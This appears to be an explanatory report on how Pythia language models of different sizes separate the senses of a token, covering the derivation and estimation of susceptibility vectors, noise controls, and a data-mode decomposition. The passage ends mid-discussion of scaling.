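# How language models of different sizes separate the senses of a token

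## What is a token sense, and what does it mean for a model to separate two of them?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. One token often has several uses, called token senses. In `3*4` the asterisk means multiplication, while in `*italics*` it marks a word for emphasis. Similarly, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution. The token has the same entry in the model's vocabulary every time, so any difference between its senses has to come from the surrounding text and how the network processes it.

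Researchers can look for this difference inside the network, but the most detailed maps come from models far smaller than those in commercial use. This leaves two questions about scale, meaning the number of parameters in a model. Does a larger model separate the same uses of a token, and does it draw finer distinctions among them?

### Tokens, loss and the parts of a network

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from the Pythia family of models, whose list has 50,304 entries. These include separate tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, up to 24 (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, *Towards Spectroscopy*, 2026).

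Given the preceding tokens x, called the context, the model assigns every entry on the list a probability of being the next token. The probability of token y is p(y | x, w), where w stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on y is −log p(y | x, w). This is about 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text.

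The computation starts from a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, its token embedding. A stack of layers then revises the vector. In the notation that Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) use in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, slightly simplified, the vector after layer l is

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(l) from a feed-forward network that works on each position by itself. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities.

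An attention head moves information between token positions. It scores the current token against each token available to it, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the Pythia models, a head can use only the current token and earlier ones. Each layer has several heads, each with its own learned way of scoring.

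These layers have to use context to separate a token's senses because the embedding combines all of its uses in one vector. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) lists the nearest neighbours of "rock" among the token embeddings of BERT, an older language model. They include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk", so the starting vector reflects both the geological and the musical sense.

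### Dictionary senses and functional uses

Linguists divide what this report calls dictionary senses into two kinds. In homonymy, the meanings are unrelated, as when "match" means a stick for lighting fires or a sports contest. In polysemy, the meanings are related, as when "newspaper" means a printed object or the organisation that publishes it. Polysemy is much more common, and Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, cite an estimate that it affects about 80 per cent of English words.

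People treat these distinctions as a matter of degree. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) asked annotators to rate how similar a word's meaning was across two short sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with unrelated meanings averaged 0.17, pairs with related senses 0.73, and pairs with the same sense 0.89. Related senses were rated much closer to identical senses than to unrelated meanings, so a model that placed the two senses of "newspaper" near each other would not obviously be wrong.

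A token can also have functional uses, which are roles in grammar, code or formatting that a dictionary does little to explain. An opening parenthesis can introduce the argument of a function, as in `f(x)`, or a multiple-choice option, as in `(a)`. A slash can divide two numbers, separate the parts of a date or separate directories in a file path. The token `00` can give the minutes in a time of day or a byte in hexadecimal code, and a double quotation mark can open or close a quotation. All these examples come from Gordon and colleagues, and they are typical of the evidence from susceptibility vectors, which record how each part of a network responds when one token in one context gets more weight in the data. Most of that evidence concerns functional uses, so it applies to the senses of a word like "bank" only by extension.

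The two kinds of evidence also differ in how tightly they control the context. Rivière and Trott used sentence pairs that differ by a single word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 token sequences of natural text from each of 13 sources, including program code, court opinions and mathematics exercises. Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis tend to appear in different kinds of document, so if a network responds differently to them, part of the difference may reflect the kind of document rather than the asterisk's role. This problem is much smaller with the single-word pairs.

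### Reading a token and predicting it

"Internal representation" can mean at least two things here, and they can come apart.

The more familiar one is the activation vector, the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token position. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the vectors at "lamb" in their two sentences. At that position, the network has already received "lamb" as input, along with "marinated" or "friendly", and it uses the vector to help predict what comes after "lamb".

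The other is how a prediction depends on the network's parts. Here the token has not yet entered the network. After the model has read "She liked the marinated", "lamb" is one of 50,304 candidates for the next position, and we can ask which attention heads matter to the loss on "lamb" in that context. Susceptibility vectors describe this dependence, so the y in p(y | x, w) is always the token that the model has to predict, and only the preceding text can distinguish its uses. In `3*4`, only the 3 and the text before it can help distinguish the use of `*`, because the 4 comes after it.

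During training, a model both reads and predicts every token in the text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) explain in *PolyPythias* that the Pythia models train on sequences of 2,049 tokens, which yield 2,048 inputs and 2,048 targets, where each target is the token that follows its input. Pythia keeps one matrix for tokens that it reads and another for tokens that it predicts, whereas models such as GPT-2 use a single matrix for both. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared the two matrices in Pythia models from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them related but far from identical.

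The two measures could disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose an article about fishing uses "the Avon bank" to mean the riverside, an article about mortgages uses it to mean a lender, and both later repeat the words "the Avon". A model can then predict "bank" by copying, because some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The same heads could do this in both articles, so the two predictions would depend on the network in much the same way, even though the senses differ. But once "bank" has entered the network, its activation vector can also take in information from the surrounding text about trout or interest rates, so the two vectors may end up far apart.

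A model can also predict the same sense of a token in different ways. In two articles about lenders, for example, it might predict "bank" by copying in one and from the general subject of the text in the other. So a split in activation vectors does not guarantee a split in susceptibility vectors, or the reverse, and it matters which one an experiment measured.

Neither measure can separate two senses when the clue comes after the token, because the network reads from left to right. In "The match burned my fingers" and "The match ended without a winner", the network has read the same two words when it reaches the end of "match". Haber and Poesio tried GPT-2 on sentences of this form, got identical vectors for the ambiguous word, and left the model out of their analysis. Rivière and Trott dropped the verbs from their test material for the same reason, since the clue to "broke" in "broke the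 promise" comes after the verb. The susceptibility vectors would also be identical, because the same context followed by the same token is the same data point.

A model separates two uses of a token when, over many occurrences, the vectors for one use tend to lie closer to each other than to the vectors for the other use. Separation is a matter of degree, and it may or may not affect what the model goes on to write.

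### Why the comparison needs a family of models

Comparing two arbitrary models of different sizes would show little about the effect of size, because they would probably also differ in training text and perhaps in tokenizer. If their tokenizers differed, a token of one might not exist in the other. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia* to remove these differences. None of the commonly used model suites they surveyed, which included GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, combined public training data, a consistent training order and a consistent design across sizes. Pythia originally had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the same tokenizer and in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. The suite now also has models with 14 and 31 million parameters.

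Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the full Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents, but the two smallest models exist only in the full-Pile version, according to Nicolini and colleagues. A comparison that starts at 14 million parameters should therefore use only the full-Pile models. Two training runs of the same size can also differ by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues released nine extra runs for each size up to 410 million parameters, so researchers can check whether a difference between sizes is bigger than the difference between runs, but only up to that size.

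A very small model may also be bad at the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares five Pythia models on a single task and reports accuracy of at least 92.9 per cent for the four larger models, but only 30 to 67 per cent for the 70-million-parameter model. Several other measurements also diverged at that size.

Other parts of a model's design also change with its size, as the table shows. The figures for models with 70 million parameters or more come from Biderman and colleagues. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives the layers, width and heads of the two smallest models, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives their parameter counts. Width is the length of the vector at each position, and the last column is the total number of heads, calculated as layers times heads per layer.

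| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 4 | 24 |
| 31M | 4.7 million | 6 | 256 | 8 | 48 |
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 |
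| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 |

The models are named for their total parameter counts, which overstate the relative size of the small ones. The two vocabulary matrices hold over 90 per cent of the parameters in the 14M model, but only about 15 per cent in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B model therefore has a hundred times as many parameters as the 14M model in total, but about a thousand times as many outside these matrices. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the count that excludes the matrices for most purposes.

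The number of layers and heads also doesn't always increase with model size. The 1B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has fewer layers and only a third as many heads. If separating some senses depends on the number of heads, it may not improve smoothly with parameter count.

The number of heads matters for the measurement itself, since a susceptibility vector has one entry per component. Gordon and colleagues report 32 components for the 14M model and 410 for the 1.4B model. Both figures exceed the number of heads, by the number of layers plus two. One feed-forward network per layer and the two vocabulary matrices would account for the surplus, though the paper describes its components as attention heads. (Nicolini and colleagues list eight heads per layer for the 14M model, but the count of 32 fits four.)

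### Three grades of the claim

The claim that language models separate token senses can be weak or strong. The weak version is that in at least one model, the vectors for two uses of a token fall into different groups, so a single small network is enough to establish it.

A grouping persists if occurrences that group together in a small model still group together when their vectors are computed again in a larger one. Persistence would suggest that the grouping reflects something in the language rather than a quirk of one small network, but it would not show that the larger model does anything more than the small one.

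The strongest grade is refinement, where the larger model divides occurrences that the smaller one groups together. For instance, it might separate the asterisks that open italics from those that close them, while the smaller model puts both in one group. This is what people usually mean when they say that larger models make finer distinctions, and it is the hardest of the three grades to test. Distances between lists of 32 numbers can't be compared directly with distances between lists of 410, so a test has to measure the gap between two uses relative to the spread of all the other vectors in the same model. If no finer split appears in the larger model, the measurement may have missed it, since the method also has to work on a much bigger network.

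## How is a susceptibility vector computed for a token in its context?

Suppose the training data contained slightly more cases of "lamb" after "She liked the marinated". Training would produce a slightly different network, and some attention heads would be more involved in the difference than others. Identifying those heads by retraining would be far too slow, since every occurrence of every token would need a new run. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) instead estimates the response from the existing network. It perturbs the network's weights at random many times and records which losses rise and fall together. It then uses a theorem from statistical physics to convert these joint fluctuations into a response to the data.

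### From a change in the data to a covariance

Let q(x, y) be the probability of drawing context x followed by token y from the training data. Let q′ be another distribution, for instance one that contains only program code. Mixing in a small share h of q′ gives

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

A network with weights w has average loss L(w) on q and L′(w) on q′. Its loss on the mixture is L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w), which changes with h at the rate ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

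The next ingredient is a tempered posterior, a probability distribution over weight settings that favours low loss:

p_h(w) = exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w) / Z_h.

π(w) is the prior probability of each setting, before any data are seen, and Z_h is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The sample size n and the inverse temperature β together set how strongly the distribution favours low loss. Given equal priors, a setting whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's is 5 per cent as probable if nβ is 30, and 74 per cent as probable if nβ is 3.

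An observable φ is any number calculated from the weights. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the posterior average of φ, E_h[φ], changes with h at h = 0, divided by nβ.

The derivation takes only a few lines. The average is a ratio,

E_h[φ] = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w) dw / Z_h.

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβ ΔL(w), so the numerator contributes −nβ E[φ ΔL]. But Z_h is an integral of the same exponential, so it changes too, and contributes +nβ E[φ] E[ΔL]. Together they give

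−nβ (E[φ ΔL] − E[φ] E[ΔL]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

Everything on the right refers to the original data, so nobody has to change the data or retrain anything.

Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down. A wall with one small gap divides the grid into two halves. At some temperatures, the covariance of a single spin in the left half with the total spin of that half was more than 25 times its covariance with the total spin of the right half. The fluctuations alone showed which side of the wall the spin was on. In a language model, the attention heads correspond to the two halves, and a token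 in its context to the single spin.

The contrast in the magnet nearly vanished at another temperature, where the spins fluctuated together across the whole grid, even though the wall was still there. So the choice of nβ could matter a good deal for a language model as well.

The theorem also covers less than the word "response" suggests. It describes how an average over many weight settings shifts under a tiny change in the data, but it doesn't predict the single setting where an actual training run ends.

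### One token in one context

To study a single occurrence, let q′ put all its probability on one context x and one next token y. L′(w) is then the loss on that token, written ℓ_xy(w), and the formula becomes

χ_xy = −Cov[φ, ℓ_xy − L].

Baker and colleagues call this the per-token susceptibility. The token's excess loss, ℓ_xy − L, measures how much worse the model predicts this token than it predicts text on average.

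Per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution. Their average over any other distribution q′ is the susceptibility to q′, meaning the response to mixing in data from q′. Baker and colleagues checked this in a model with 3 million parameters by comparing these averages with susceptibilities measured by actually mixing datasets. The correlation across heads and datasets was 0.958. The expected slope was 10, because new data made up one tenth of each mixture, and the measured slope was 9.79.

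An invented example with an ordinary observable and only three random draws of the weights shows how the formula can separate two uses of a token.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Excess loss, first use | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Excess loss, second use | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For the first use, the products of observable and excess loss are 0, 0.02 and 0.06, with a mean of about 0.0267. Subtracting the product of the two means, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, leaves a covariance of about 0.0067, so the susceptibility is −0.0067. For the second use, the mean product is about 0.0133, the covariance is −0.0067 and the susceptibility is +0.0067.

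The token therefore gets opposite responses in its two uses, although its mean excess loss is 0.1 in both. Baker and colleagues found a real example of opposite responses in one head of their model. In scientific papers, the token "to" mostly had a positive susceptibility as an ordinary English word and a negative one inside LaTeX commands such as `\to`, which prints an arrow.

### Moving one component at a time

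The observable that Baker and colleagues use belongs to a single component C, usually one attention head. They split the weights w into v, the weights of the component, and u, all the others. The trained values are w* = (u*, v*). The observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)].

The term in square brackets is the rise in average loss above its trained level. The Dirac delta δ keeps only the weight settings where every weight outside the component has its trained value, so φ_C measures how much the loss rises when only this component's weights change.

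The delta causes a practical problem. A random draw of all the weights will essentially never leave u exactly at u*, so there is no way to evaluate φ_C at such a draw. In their appendix, Baker and colleagues get round this with two sets of draws. In the restricted set, only the component's weights move, and in the full set, all the weights move. Write K for the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), and f for the token's excess loss. Their estimate is then

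χ = −mean_C[K f] + mean_C[K] × mean_full[f],

where mean_C is an average over the restricted draws and mean_full an average over the full ones. The full draws come in through Z_h. The delta confines every term that contains φ_C to the restricted draws, but the factor E[ΔL] came from differentiating Z_h, which is an integral over all the weights.

This is slightly different from the covariance in the three-draw example. Rearranging the terms gives

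χ = −Cov_C[K, f] + mean_C[K] × (mean_full[f] − mean_C[f]).

The extra term can change the sign of the susceptibility. Suppose the three draws for the first use were restricted draws, with a mean rise in loss of 0.2 and a mean excess loss of 0.1. If the full draws also had a mean excess loss of 0.1, the extra term would be zero and the susceptibility would stay at −0.0067. If their mean excess loss were 0.15, the extra term would be 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the susceptibility would be +0.0033. A component's susceptibility therefore depends partly on how the token's loss changes when the weights in the rest of the network move.

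Because of the delta, the formula should strictly also include a factor for how probable it is, under the full posterior, that the other weights have their trained values. Nobody computes this factor. It is the same for every token, so it only scales all of a component's susceptibilities equally, and Elliott and Murfet show that a later rescaling step removes it exactly.

### Drawing the weight settings

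Sampling from the posterior over all possible weights is infeasible for a neural network. It would also mix in settings that have little to do with the network under study. Baker and colleagues therefore use a localized posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²),

where L_n is the loss on a finite sample of text. The second term lowers the probability of settings far from the trained weights, and γ sets how quickly. With γ at 300, a weight that had no effect on the loss would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of about 0.058.

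The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which resembles ordinary training with noise added. For the restricted draws, each step changes the component's weights according to

v_new = v − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_m(v) + γ (v − v*)] + noise.

The gradient ∇L_m, computed on a small batch of text, pushes the weights towards lower loss. The γ term pulls them back towards their trained values. Gaussian noise, with variance equal to the step size ε, keeps the weights from settling. With the settings for the 3-million-parameter model, the γ term removes 15 per cent of a weight's distance from its trained value at each step, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

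A chain is one such sequence of steps, and a draw is a set of weights recorded along the way. The table lists the main settings used to compute per-token susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter model and in the Pythia models that Gordon and colleagues studied.

| Model | γ | nβ | Step size ε | Chains | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 3M | 300 | 30 | 0.001 | 4 | 100 |
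| Pythia, 14M to 160M | 300 | 3 | 0.00001 | 4 | 100 |
| Pythia, 410M and 1.4B | 300 | 10 | 0.00001 | 4 | 100 |

The step sizes in the first row are not directly comparable with those in the other two. Gordon and colleagues, unlike Baker and colleagues, used a preconditioned version of SGLD, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. Gordon and colleagues also took 55 to 200 steps between draws, depending on the model, because neighbouring steps give nearly the same weights and so add little information.

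nβ was 3 for every Pythia model up to 160 million parameters and 10 for the two larger ones, so a difference between a small and a large model could come partly from the sampling. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of these settings on the estimates "remains poorly understood", and they name the quality of the sampling as the main limitation of their method.

There is a mathematical guarantee, but it covers a different situation. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that the estimate from a finite dataset approaches the true susceptibility as nβ grows without limit while β shrinks to zero. Values of 3 or 10 are a long way from that limit, and the proof concerns exact averages over the posterior, which SGLD only approximates. The covariance for a finite dataset does have an exact meaning of its own, though. Apart from a constant factor, it is the rate at which the posterior average of φ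 changes when one training example gets more weight. (If φ is the loss on some other token, the same covariance is a Bayesian influence function.)

### From single responses to a vector

Repeating the estimate for every component gives the susceptibility vector,

χ_xy = (χ for C₁, χ for C₂, …, χ for C_H),

where H is the number of components. Each component needs its own restricted chains, so the cost grows with H, but all tokens share the same draws. For the 32 components of the 14M model, four chains of 100 draws make 12,800 restricted weight settings. At each one, the computer only has to work out the loss on every token of interest.

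The raw vectors are hard to compare because the components mostly respond alike. In Baker and colleagues' model, a single pattern, nearly uniform across the heads, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. Distances between raw vectors would therefore mostly measure how strongly the whole network responds to a token rather than which heads are involved.

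Gordon and colleagues rescale the numbers in two steps. For each component, they subtract its mean over all tokens and divide by its standard deviation, which removes the missing factor. Then, for each token's vector, they subtract the mean of its entries from every entry. If two occurrences have the vectors (2.1, 1.9) and (−0.9, −1.1) after the first step, the second step turns both into (0.1, −0.1), even though they were far apart.

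So the final vector records how each component responds relative to the others. If every head had produced the values −0.0067 and +0.0067 from the three-draw example, the second step would have erased the difference between the two uses. This step makes the measure better at picking out differences in mechanism, but a model could then treat two uses of a token differently without the vectors showing it.

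### What a positive or negative value means

Baker and colleagues subtract each component's mean before reading the sign, so zero represents the component's average response. A negative value means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, as expected if the component helps to predict the token. They call this expression. A positive value means that the same changes tend to make the token more probable, as if the component had been keeping its probability down, which they call suppression. A component might suppress a token by raising the probability of a different one.

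A simplified case shows where the sign can come from. Imagine a component with one weight v, where the average loss rises as λv²/2 as the weight moves away from its trained value, and the loss on one token rises as κv²/2. The numbers λ and κ measure how sharply each loss curves upward. Without the γ term, the susceptibility works out as

χ = −(κ − λ) / (2 (nβ)² λ).

A token that is more sensitive to the weight than average (κ > λ) gets a negative value, and a less sensitive one gets a positive value. Here, "suppression" means only that the token depends on the weight less than most tokens do. Elliott and Murfet derive the same term in their general expansion but set it aside as uninformative because it averages to zero over all tokens. The term still differs from one token to the next, so dismissing it seems premature. They focus more on a second term, which depends on how lopsided the loss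 is around its minimum.

A more direct way to test whether a head helps with a token is to switch off the head's output (ablation) and see whether the loss on the token rises. Baker and colleagues did this for two heads on two datasets and found almost no correlation with the susceptibilities. They think this suggests that susceptibilities carry new information, which may be right. But removing a head that expresses a token should presumably raise the loss on that token, so the result leaves the terms "expression" and "suppression" with little independent support. A preliminary comparison of susceptibilities with the direct effects of network parts on token scores also found no simple relation. The vectors can still separate two uses of a token, because that requires only that the responses to them differ.

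### What plain noise gives instead

Any random perturbation of the weights would produce some covariances, so Gordon and colleagues tested whether the posterior is needed by setting nβ to zero in the 14M model. This removes the loss gradient from the update rule, so the draws are Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They computed susceptibility vectors from these draws for the same 780,000 token occurrences and ran the same clustering algorithm, which looks for groups of occurrences with similar vectors.

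| | Localized posterior | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Mean token entropy within a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The first principal component is the pattern that accounts for the most variance. It left only 13 per cent of the variance unexplained with noise, against 29 per cent with the posterior, so the model's components differed less from one another with noise. Token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens in a cluster are, was higher for the posterior, so its clusters more often grouped different tokens together. Multiplying the number of clusters by their mean size gives about 498,000 occurrences for the posterior and 163,000 for noise, if no occurrence counts twice.

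The posterior and noise also gave different clusters for the uses of individual tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks formed separate clusters with the posterior but not with noise. In HTML code, noise still produced a cluster for `</`, which begins a closing tag, but not for the `<` that begins an opening tag.

The quotation marks are the most telling result here. They show that at least some distinctions between a token's uses appear only when the loss shapes the draws, and not when random noise disturbs the weights. Random noise still gave 288 clusters, but this control removes the loss only from the choice of draws. The observable and the token's excess loss still come from the trained network.

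The one-weight example suggests why noise does worse. Under noise with variance 1/γ, the susceptibility becomes −λ(κ − λ)/(2γ²). If the average loss curves ten times as sharply for one weight as for another, and the token's loss curves twice as sharply as the average loss for both, then the sharper weight contributes a hundred times as much under noise. The two weights contribute equally under the posterior without the γ term. A few very sensitive directions could therefore dominate every component's response to noise, which would fit the high correlations between components that Gordon and colleagues found with noise.

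The same calculation shows that the two methods overlap. In the localized posterior, the variance of the weight is 1/(nβλ + γ). With nβ = 3 and γ = 300, the loss restrains the weight as much as the γ term does only when λ reaches 100. For weights that affect the loss much less, the posterior draws are nearly the same as plain noise, leaving aside the preconditioning.

Gordon and colleagues conclude from this control that the shape of the loss around the trained weights matters to their method. But setting nβ to zero also lets the sensitive weights move further, so the noise probably disturbs the network more than the posterior draws do. The worse clusters could reflect the size of the disturbance as well as its shape. Gordon and colleagues also note that there is no clear metric for cluster quality, and they describe the control only for the 14M model. A stricter test would shrink the noise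 for each component until it raised the average loss by the same amount as the posterior draws, and then look for the quotation marks again.

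## Why would two uses of one token get different susceptibility vectors?

The formula for a susceptibility contains only the losses of a network at slightly different weights. It doesn't refer to meaning or grammar, so the different vectors for the asterisks in `3*4` and `*italics*` need an explanation. Gordon and colleagues look for one in the network's training text, which contains statistical patterns that link contexts to continuations. They call these patterns modes. On their account, two uses of a token get different vectors when their contexts follow different modes and the network responds to the difference.

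### Splitting next-token probabilities into modes

The definition of a mode comes from Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Imagine a table with a column for every possible context of some fixed length and a row for every possible next token. Each entry is q(y | x), the probability that token y follows context x in real text. Multiply each column by √q(x), so that common contexts count for more, and apply singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of simple patterns. Undoing the weighting then gives

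q(y | x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y).

Each α indexes one mode. The loading v_α(x) measures how strongly the context x takes part in the mode, and u_α(y) does the same for the continuation y. The singular value s_α measures the mode's size.

The simplest mode is what Chen and Murfet call an absolute bigram, where y always follows x and never follows anything else. Its singular value is √q(x), so a context with a probability of one in 10,000 gives a singular value of 0.01. If y follows every context in some set, and nothing outside it, the set forms a single mode.

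Chen and Murfet also computed approximate modes from the Pile, using contexts of one to three tokens. With one-token contexts, the largest mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" mainly to a comma. A mode for two-token contexts links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the token "to". This mode does not match a single sense of "to", which introduces a verb after "in order" but is a preposition after "in response". Both contexts have the same loading on this mode, so only other modes could separate the two uses.

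The loadings have a simple interpretation. For any mode with a positive singular value,

v_α(x) = (1/s_α) Σ_y q(y | x) u_α(y),

so they depend only on the probabilities of all the tokens that could come next. Two contexts for "lamb" differ on these modes only if they give different probabilities to "lamb" or to its rivals. After "She liked the marinated", the rivals probably include "chicken" and "tofu". After "She liked the friendly", they are more likely to be "dog" and "neighbour". The sense of "lamb" therefore shows up in the other words that could have taken its place.

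### Writing a susceptibility vector as a sum over modes

The propensity of a context–token pair is

s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) u_β(y).

The response vector χ_αβ has two indices because the context pattern of one mode can combine with the continuation pattern of another, and each combination has its own vector. The covariance formula for susceptibilities gives this vector when the loss on one token is replaced by a weighted sum of the losses on all context–token pairs. The weights come from the two patterns and the frequencies of the contexts.

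The loss on a single token is itself a sum of these pattern losses, multiplied by the token's propensities. The covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so Gordon and colleagues obtain

χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄,

where χ̄ is the same for every occurrence of every token.

Now take one token y in two contexts, x and x′. The χ̄ terms cancel, and u_β(y) is the same in both, which leaves

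χ_xy − χ_x′y = Σ_αβ [v_α(x) − v_α(x′)] u_β(y) χ_αβ.

A term is zero if the two contexts have the same loading on pattern α, if the token has no part in pattern β, or if no component responds to the combination. Two uses can therefore get different vectors only if their contexts differ on a pattern that the network responds to. Even then, the terms can cancel, and the rescaling that Gordon and colleagues apply before clustering removes any difference that is equal across all components.

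The decomposition is exact for the raw vectors, but the same algebra works for any complete set of perpendicular patterns, including the trivial set where each pattern is a single context–token pair. Modes would be special if networks responded strongly to a few large ones and hardly at all to the rest, and the algebra alone doesn't establish that they do.

### A full stop and what follows it

Pythia-14M has separate clusters for capitalized words after a full stop and for newlines after a full stop. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the theory with a toy version of this case. It has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, x_C, and a newline always follows the second, x_N. The third, x_E, is ambiguous, since a capitalized word follows it with probability a and a newline with probability b.

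With a = b = 1/2, the weighted table is

| | x_C | x_N | x_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word | 1/√3 | 0 | 1/(2√3) |
| Newline | 0 | 1/√3 | 1/(2√3) |

and its singular values are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The first mode adds the two continuations together, and all three contexts load on it equally. The second contrasts capitalized words with newlines. The loading of x_C on the second mode is √(3/2) ≈ 1.22, and that of the capitalized word is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the propensity is their product, 0.87. The ambiguous context has a loading of zero, so its propensity is zero too.

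Three contexts need three context patterns, however. The third pattern, which contrasts the two clear contexts with the ambiguous one, has a singular value of zero because the probabilities for x_E are exactly the average of those for x_C and x_N. It adds nothing to the probabilities, but the decomposition of a susceptibility vector still includes it.

The next table gives the capitalized word's propensities, calculated from these definitions. Each number applies to both continuation patterns because the word has the same loading on each.

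| Context pattern | Singular value | In the clear context x_C | In the ambiguous context x_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All contexts alike | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2. Capitalized word against newline | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 3. Clear against ambiguous | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The difference between the two susceptibility vectors is therefore

0.87 (χ₂₁ + χ₂₂) + 1.5 (χ₃₁ + χ₃₂).

Gordon and colleagues emphasize the second mode, which corresponds to χ₂₂, but χ₂₂ is only one of four terms, and the third pattern has larger coefficients. The third pattern contributes nothing to the probabilities, but a network can still respond to it because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Suppose a network gives the two continuations 90 and 10 per cent in the clear contexts and 50 per cent each in the ambiguous one. The probabilities add up to one in each context, but the two losses add up to 2.41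 in a clear context and 1.39 in the ambiguous one.

The example also fails a condition that Gordon and colleagues set for the decomposition to be useful, which is that the diagonal terms, where α and β are the same, should dominate. They expect this when a token follows its context for a clear reason. The capitalized word in x_C follows its context with probability one, which is as clear as a case can be, yet it has a propensity of 0.87 on the off-diagonal pair (2, 1) as well as on (2, 2).

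A deeper problem is that, over the complete set of patterns, the squared distance between the propensities of two pairs with different contexts is always 1/q(x) + 1/q(x′), however alike the contexts are. In the toy model it is 6. Changing a to 0.9 makes x_E behave much more like x_C, and the clear context's propensity on the second diagonal mode drops from 0.87 to 0.02. But the squared distance stays at 6, and the gap between the two contexts' loadings on the third pattern grows from 2.12 to 2.44.

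Gordon and colleagues argue that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar propensities, and therefore similar susceptibility vectors. The propensities are never similar over all patterns, but they can be similar over the large modes, and Gordon and colleagues allow for a cutoff of this kind. The vectors are then similar only if the network also responds weakly to everything below the cutoff. So the grouping depends on how the network generalizes as well as on the statistics of the text.

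The theory separates contexts rather than senses. In the toy model, the capitalized word opens a new sentence in both x_C and x_E, but its vectors can still differ. Two senses will form separate groups only if their contexts differ more between the senses than within each one, on patterns that matter to the network.

### Would a larger model separate more uses?

The theory suggests that if a larger network responds to more modes, fewer terms in the difference formula vanish, so two uses that had nearly the same vector in a small network may get different ones in a large network.

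Chen and Murfet give some reasons to believe the premise. A network has a limited capacity to memorize absolute bigrams, so they think it plausible that modes beyond that capacity have almost no effect on its gradients. They also expect a network to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. Their main theorem shows that, under assumptions of this kind, removing the smallest modes from the data hardly changes estimates of the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a network's loss surface is near the trained weights.

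This makes a cutoff plausible, but the theorem is about a different quantity and doesn't show how the cutoff moves as parameters are added. Gordon and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a network with 3 million parameters, whose responses to broad classes of pattern were small early in training and then grew, but that is an effect of training time rather than model size. The higher nβ used for the two largest Pythia models could also shift the cutoff by itself, since Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial".

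The step from more modes to better separation is shakier, I would say, than the premise, because extra modes can also blur groups.

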